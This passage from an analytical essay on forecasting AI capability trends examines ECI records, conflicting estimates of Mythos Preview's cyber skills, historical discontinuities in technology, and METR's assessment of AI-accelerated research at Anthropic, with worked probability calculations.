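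Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, about 7 points above the old line, or about 4 if the revisions that lifted GPT-6 Astra by 3 points raised Fable 5.2's score equally. The model came seven months after Mythos Preview, and Fable 5.1 had been back near the line in between, so it is better to treat Fable 5.2 as a new jump and judge it by the releases that follow.

### Two estimates of the same cyber skills

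Anthropic's strongest claims for Mythos Preview concerned cybersecurity, where two independent analyses disagree by half a year.

| Analysis | Mythos Preview, months ahead | GPT-5.5, months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| *How good is Mythos?* (May) | 0.75 (90th percentile 2.6) | 1.36 (90th percentile 4.8) |
| Epoch AI (June) | 7 (90% interval 3 to 13) | 3 (90% interval 1 to 5) |

*How good is Mythos?* fitted a separate trend in log-odds to the earlier record scores on each cyber benchmark with enough data. It resampled the data to estimate how far Mythos was ahead of each trend, and took the median across benchmarks in each resample. Its author calls the result a sanity check, not a formal meta-analysis. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber version of the ECI and compared Mythos with a linear trend since early 2025.

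The ranges for Mythos Preview do not quite overlap, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference. One cause is that testers had used two versions of the model. Epoch AI found that an early internal version was very close to GPT-5.5, while the version that partners received in April was much stronger. According to the May analysis, no model had completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network attack, in any reported attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute later found that the April version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

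The choice of benchmarks also matters. On CyberGym, where systems must reproduce known software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* treats this result as its strongest evidence against a large jump, on the view that CyberGym still has room for improvement. But Epoch AI suspects the test is essentially saturated, partly because about 5% of its flaw descriptions are too vague. Epoch AI's index also includes newer and harder tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, on which Mythos Preview had a large lead.

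The median also hides a jump that appears on only some of the tests. If a model were 0, 0.5, 1, 8 and 10 months ahead on five benchmarks, the median would be 1 month and the mean 3.9. The median is a good choice if the two large leads are errors, but a poor one if the other three tests are too easy to show a difference.

Epoch AI's estimate is the better one for the version that partners received, because its tests left more room for higher scores, but it mostly measures the ability to exploit known flaws. The evidence on finding new flaws is weaker. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May, but Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in credits for its security programme, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false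 alarms in curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had reportedly already checked.

### A checklist for the next jump

- Use one scale and one edition of it. By mid-November, Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* page gave that model 157, compared with 155.9 in September. Todd was told that Anthropic had also set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 on its index. That would distort the points but not the months ahead, because the trend would stretch by the same factor.
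- Compare models of the same class, with similar size, price and purpose. If the class is new, give separate forecasts for its next model and for the next smaller one.
- Look for a measurement by someone other than the developer, and check which version of the model they tested and how much computation it used.
- Check several benchmarks with room for improvement. Leave out each one in turn. In the second public estimate for Mythos Preview, removing SWE-bench Pro alone lowered the score by 0.9 points, a third of its lead over the trend.
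- Write down what an outlier, a level shift and a change of pace would each imply for the next two comparable releases, and do not refit the trend until both have scores.

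## Forecasting when the pace itself may change

Every baseline assumes that future changes will come from the same process as past ones, with roughly the same usual gain, spread around that gain and chance of a jump. A forecaster who measures the noise well and pools hundreds of benchmarks can still be badly wrong if the process changes, as it did on the ECI in 2024.

### A forecast from August 2024

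By the end of August 2024, five models in Epoch AI's table had set an ECI record, from GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.19) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 (130.00). A straight line fitted to these five scores rises by 2.3 points a year and gives a record of 131.4 on 1 September 2025 (95% interval 124 to 139), but GPT-5 had reached 150 by that date.

A forecaster could have justified a faster pace, but none of the obvious choices comes close.

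| Pace assumed | Points a year | Forecast for 1 September 2025 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the five records | 2.3 | 131.4 | 18.6 |
| Trend of non-reasoning models | 6 | 137.2 | 12.8 |
| Pace before April 2024, with data from December 2021 | 8 | 139.6 | 10.4 |
| Pace from February to June 2024 | 11.4 | 143.6 | 6.4 |

The last three forecasts start from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on its release date. The 6 points a year come from Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models, some of which were released after August 2024, so that row benefits from hindsight. The 8 points come from a separate estimate by Epoch AI, which warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

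The baseline for jumps failed too. The four steps between the five records were each 0.3 to 1.2 points. A normal curve fitted to them puts a 5-point jump more than 9 SDs above the mean, which makes it practically impossible. The next two records, o1-mini and o1, each beat the previous record by over 6 points. The count with a weak prior did better, because it gave the first jump a 10% chance and both together a 2.5% chance.

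The size of the miss in points depends partly on the scale, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. But on any linear version of the scale, the gain between those two models was over five times the gain from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it took slightly less time. The miss also depends on the date from which the forecast is made. Ho and colleagues ran a similar forecast from September 2024 on an earlier edition of the data and describe the shortfall as slight. They say they deliberately chose the worst possible moment, just as reasoning models appeared.

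The 95% interval of the first forecast allowed for scatter around the line and uncertainty about its slope, but not for a change in the slope. No interval calculated from the old records alone could have allowed for that.

### Which curve would have predicted best

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several maths benchmarks, and another built from the second version of WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each measure. Three were a single straight line, a pair of lines (one for reasoning models and one for the rest), and a line that could bend once. The other five accelerated continuously, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

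The test used an expanding window, like the back-test of the ECI records. The researchers had decided in advance to use errors over the following six months as the main measure. They also prepared the data in four ways, one of which drew a line between successive records so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. To check whether the ranking of the curves was stable, they dropped single observations or blocks of them and ranked the curves again.

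The pair of lines predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On the ECI, they gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. However, several accelerating curves predicted almost as well on each measure, so the test shows that progress sped up but does not distinguish a single break from a continuing acceleration. The two imply very different forecasts for 2028.

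WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained for such conditions. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a break. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and maths, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress on skills that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

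A good score on this test does not mean that anyone could have predicted the break. In August 2024, no forecaster could have fitted a trend line to reasoning models, because none had come out yet.

The cause is also uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the ECI's acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and found a smaller acceleration in the time horizon, dated to October. Reasoning models also arrived alongside heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. Forecasters who do not know which of these changed the pace cannot say what would cause another change.

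### How soon a change becomes visible

If a break cannot be predicted, a forecaster can try to notice it early. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data with a known pace of progress. A typical simulation had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks, and each model was tested on a quarter of the benchmarks. At a set date the pace rose by a factor of two, four or eight, either for all models or only for some (25% according to the main text, 10% according to the appendix). They then estimated capabilities from the scores alone and fitted a line with one bend to the estimates for the best models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend was more than a set multiple of the slope before it.

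With moderate noise and all models affected, the method found a doubling within two to three months. Raising the noise from half its usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration made little difference. Detection within two to three months is plausible for the real ECI. A doubling from 14 points a year would add 1.2 points a month, and records usually fall within about 1.2 points of the trend, so after three months the record would be about 3 SDs above the old line. On a series that rises by 6 points a year, a doubling would take seven months to produce the same evidence.

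But the method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. That would raise a 10% probability of acceleration to at most 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag cases for closer study.

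On real data, the method found a bend in April 2024, after which the pace was 1.95 times as fast. That is below the threshold of 2, so the method would not have flagged the break.

### How often trends break

A forecaster needs some idea of how common such breaks are. The largest collection of cases, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), covers 38 trends in technology, from bridge spans to chess programs.

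The study measures a leap by how many years early it came. Suppose a quantity had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and an invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the leap is 95 years. The researchers counted leaps of at least 10 years, and called a leap robust if they judged it a clear departure from the earlier trend.

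| Size of leap | Number found | Robust | Trends with at least one | Trends with a robust one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 | 20 of 38 | 16 of 38 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 14 | 15 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

Nearly a third of the trends, 12 of 38, contained a clear leap of a century or more. That share is far too high for technology in general, because the researchers searched for inventions that looked discontinuous and then collected data on them. If trends with such a leap were five times as likely to enter the study as other trends, a true share of only 9% would produce the observed 32%. AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound. However, the researchers may have missed some leaps because some trends had short histories.

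The number of leaps also depends on the curve used as the trend. British warship tonnage had eleven leaps of at least ten years' progress between 1637 and 1876 when measured against straight or exponential trends, but none when measured against a hyperbola.

Robust large leaps made up 1.4% of new data points. That is close to the one in 50 that Erdil and Sevilla found for tenfold gains on AI benchmarks, but the two figures measure different events. A large leap requires a century of progress at the old rate, which is a much stricter test in a fast-moving field. Compared with the line through the five earlier ECI records, o1-mini arrived only a little over three years early. The break that threw off the forecast from August 2024 would not count as even a moderate leap, because most of the forecast's error came from the new slope.

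Changes of pace were common in the historical data too. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found at least one fairly sharp change of pace in 15 of the 38 trends. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a new class of materials appeared in the 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. In 14 of the 15 trends, a change of pace coincided with a leap. Grace infers that a leap makes further fast progress much more likely, but describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

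The figure of 14 in 15 is the chance of a leap when the pace changes, but a forecaster who has just seen a leap needs the chance that the pace will change. The study found 88 leaps, and we know from its summary only that at least 14 of them coincided with a sharp change of pace, which puts the chance at 16% or more. That is probably still well above the chance after an ordinary data point, so a leap should raise the forecaster's estimate that the pace will change, though not to near-certainty.

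Anyone watching the right trend could have seen some leaps coming. Aeroplanes became faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they could not fly far enough. When one crossed non-stop in 1919, its average speed was about four times that of the fastest liner. A benchmark that credits only finished tasks can hide progress in the same way.

Neither of the two AI trends, chess program ratings and image recognition, showed a leap equal to ten or more years of progress. But two trends are a very small sample, and both end before reasoning models appeared.

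### Why published records may be too smooth

Steady progress on a benchmark can hide a large advance, partly because of researchers' incentives. A team that wants to publish a new method needs to beat the best score but gains little from beating it by a wide margin, so it may stop improving its system once it has the record. Batch normalisation, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train, is an example. Removing it from many later image-recognition systems would badly hurt their performance, yet the paper that introduced it lowered the record error on ImageNet, a large image-labelling test, only from 4.94% to 4.82%. Other teams then achieved the rest of the improvement in small steps.

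If this is typical, past steps understate how much a new method could add when someone exploits it fully before publishing. A baseline built from those steps would be too low for a company that spends heavily and has no interest in publishing early.

One reply is that chasing records adds points along the curve but cannot hide a very large advance, since a team that beats the record by a wide margin will usually report it. Another is that the same incentives will persist. Many teams now compete for small improvements to a fairly mature technology, so progress should stay smooth. However, a new approach may start its own cycle of large early gains, as the first aeroplanes did, and researchers may not find the simplest powerful ideas first.

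The argument is most useful as a warning that steps in the record reflect when developers choose to release models as well as what they can build. At 14 points a year, a leading company that released nothing for five months and then published its best model would raise the record by almost 6 points with no change in the pace of its research. Leading companies do hold models back. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

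### Where there is no trend to extend

Erdil (2025), who co-developed the pooled model of 435 benchmarks, raises a more basic objection in *What AI can currently do is not the story*. He accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI systems can already do at some minimal level. But he argues that past scores contain almost no information about tasks these systems cannot do at all, and that forecasters who rely on those scores will expect future systems to be better versions of current ones.

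Erdil's evidence is a series of such mistakes. In 2013, two researchers expected computers to do best at tasks for which a programmer could write out the rules, but deep learning soon removed that restriction. Later in the decade, economists described AI as a technology for making predictions cheap, just before systems that write text and code became dominant. A 2016 table of what AI could do included neither programming nor mathematics. Erdil expects equally large changes over the next ten years.

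He proposes to start from the difficulty of a task and the resources available for it. The human brain shows that about 10¹⁵ calculations a second are enough to run a system with human abilities, and about 10²⁴ calculations are enough to train it. Developers already have that much computing power, so what they lack is a good enough learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ calculations. Erdil assumes that the search has so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰, that each further tenfold increase is equally likely to succeed, and that the total will grow a thousandfold by 2030. Starting from 10³⁰,

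chance of success by 2030 = 3 tenfold increases / 15 remaining = 20%

He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure is higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

The calculation is weak because its answer depends almost entirely on the assumed range. Starting from 10²⁶ gives 3/19, or 16%. Lowering only the upper limit, to 10⁴⁰, gives 3/10, or 30%. The method also estimates when AI might match the brain in general, which doesn't help forecast next year's score on a particular test. Erdil picked his examples of failed extrapolation and doesn't count the extrapolations that succeeded.

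His distinction between tasks is still sound. A forecaster can begin with the baseline if scores on a benchmark have risen past about 5%. When every system scores zero, there is no data for a baseline, so the forecaster has to ask what is missing and whether anyone is about to supply it.

### Combining the baseline with particular knowledge

Forecasters often know something specific about the coming year, such as a planned training run or a promising new method. They can combine it with the baseline by forecasting twice, once for an unchanged process and once for a changed one, and then weighting the two results:

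P(jump) = w × P(jump if the process changes) + (1 − w) × P(jump if it stays the same)

Here w is the probability that the process changes.

Suppose we want to forecast whether the ECI record will rise by at least 20 points in a year. If the process stays the same, the expected rise is 14 points. An SD of 3 is reasonable because the 12-month rises since 2024, calculated earlier, ranged from about 10 to 16 points. A rise of 20 points is then 2 SDs above the mean, so the probability of at least 20 is 2.3%. If the pace doubles, the expected rise is 28 points. With an SD of 5, because the new pace is less certain, the probability is 95%. If the pace increases by only 40%, the expected rise is 19.6 points and the probability, again with an SD of 5, is 47%.

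| Weight on a changed process | Chance of 20 points if the new pace is 1.4 times the old | Chance of 20 points if the new pace is twice the old |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 4% | 7% |
| 10% | 7% | 12% |
| 25% | 13% | 25% |
| 50% | 25% | 48% |
| 75% | 36% | 71% |

If a change would double the pace, adding 10 percentage points to the weight on that change raises the final probability by 9 percentage points. At a weight of 25%, the changed process accounts for over nine-tenths of the final probability, so a careful estimate of the ordinary spread adds little to this forecast. The baseline matters much more for a rise of 15 points, which has a 37% chance even without a change.

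The table assumes that the new pace holds for the whole year. If the pace doubled halfway through the year instead, the expected rise would be 21 points, and the chance of gaining at least 20 points would fall from 95% to 58%.

History gives only a rough starting point for how much weight to put on a change of pace. The ECI had one well-supported change in the three and a half years from March 2023. That rate implies about a 25% chance of a change in any one year, but a single event is consistent with a yearly chance anywhere from 1% to 80%. Specific knowledge then moves the weight up or down, provided the baseline does not already include it.

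A larger training run is the easiest factor to count twice, because computing budgets were already growing throughout the period that produced the 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year, so a training run four times as large as last year's may only continue the usual trend. A run well above that is better treated as a level shift, which raises the score once without a lasting change of pace. If it added 4.8 points, the gap between Claude Mythos Preview and the next Opus model on Anthropic's index, the expected rise would be 18.8 points and the chance of 20 or more would be 34%.

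A new method deserves extra weight in a forecast only if similar claims of a breakthrough have usually been right. Reasoning models changed the trend, but a forecaster should compare them with all the methods that developers presented as breakthroughs, including those that had no visible effect on record scores.

AI systems that do more of the research could cause a lasting acceleration, because each improvement might speed up the next. But companies have used AI tools in research for years, so the past trend already includes the effect of those tools. Forecasters should give more weight to a lasting acceleration only if AI's contribution to research is growing faster than before.

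The forecaster should also revise the weight on a doubled pace as scores arrive. Over three months, the expected rise is 3.5 points if the pace is unchanged and 7 if it has doubled. If actual rises scatter around these values with an SD of 2, a rise of 7 points is 4.6 times as probable under the doubled pace as under the unchanged one, and it raises a weight of 25% to 61%. A rise of 3.5 points instead lowers the 25% to 7%.

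### Whether AI-driven research has already quickened progress

The most direct evidence of a new change of pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data, including results for unreleased models. The Indian Express quotes the main result, which is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, measured on the company's version of the ECI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's broader judgement, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports how far the estimate varies.

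| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, its own models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) |

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If that guess is right, Anthropic's pace without the extra help from AI would be about 1.2 times its old pace.

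This conclusion depends heavily on the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone were compatible with a single step up at Mythos Preview and an unchanged pace afterwards, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. Including them also raised the estimate above the 1.7 times that Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

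Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". Staff who answered informal polls put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them quickly and because individual productivity is not the same as the company's overall speed.

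The benchmarks may also exaggerate the change. According to Infobae, METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. Epoch AI reported on 17 November that it had tried six models on its own staff's work, including the two that lead the ECI, and that none met its standard for employees.

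The gap between 1.9 times for Anthropic and 1.4 times for all developers is the most important detail for forecasting the overall record. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Anthropic may also have been catching up, since its Opus models were well below the field's trend in 2025 and close to it in 2026. A company that is catching up speeds up even if the leaders do not. The public ECI had also shown no clear acceleration by September 2026, when Epoch AI still described two years of records as a straight line.

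For Anthropic's own models, it is now better to assume that the process has changed. For the ECI record over the next year, it is defensible to put a weight of 50% to 75% on a changed process with a pace 1.4 times the old one. This gives a 25% to 36% chance of a 20-point rise, compared with 2% under the unchanged baseline. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding, so the forecaster should be ready to lower the weight if the next few records return to the old trend line.
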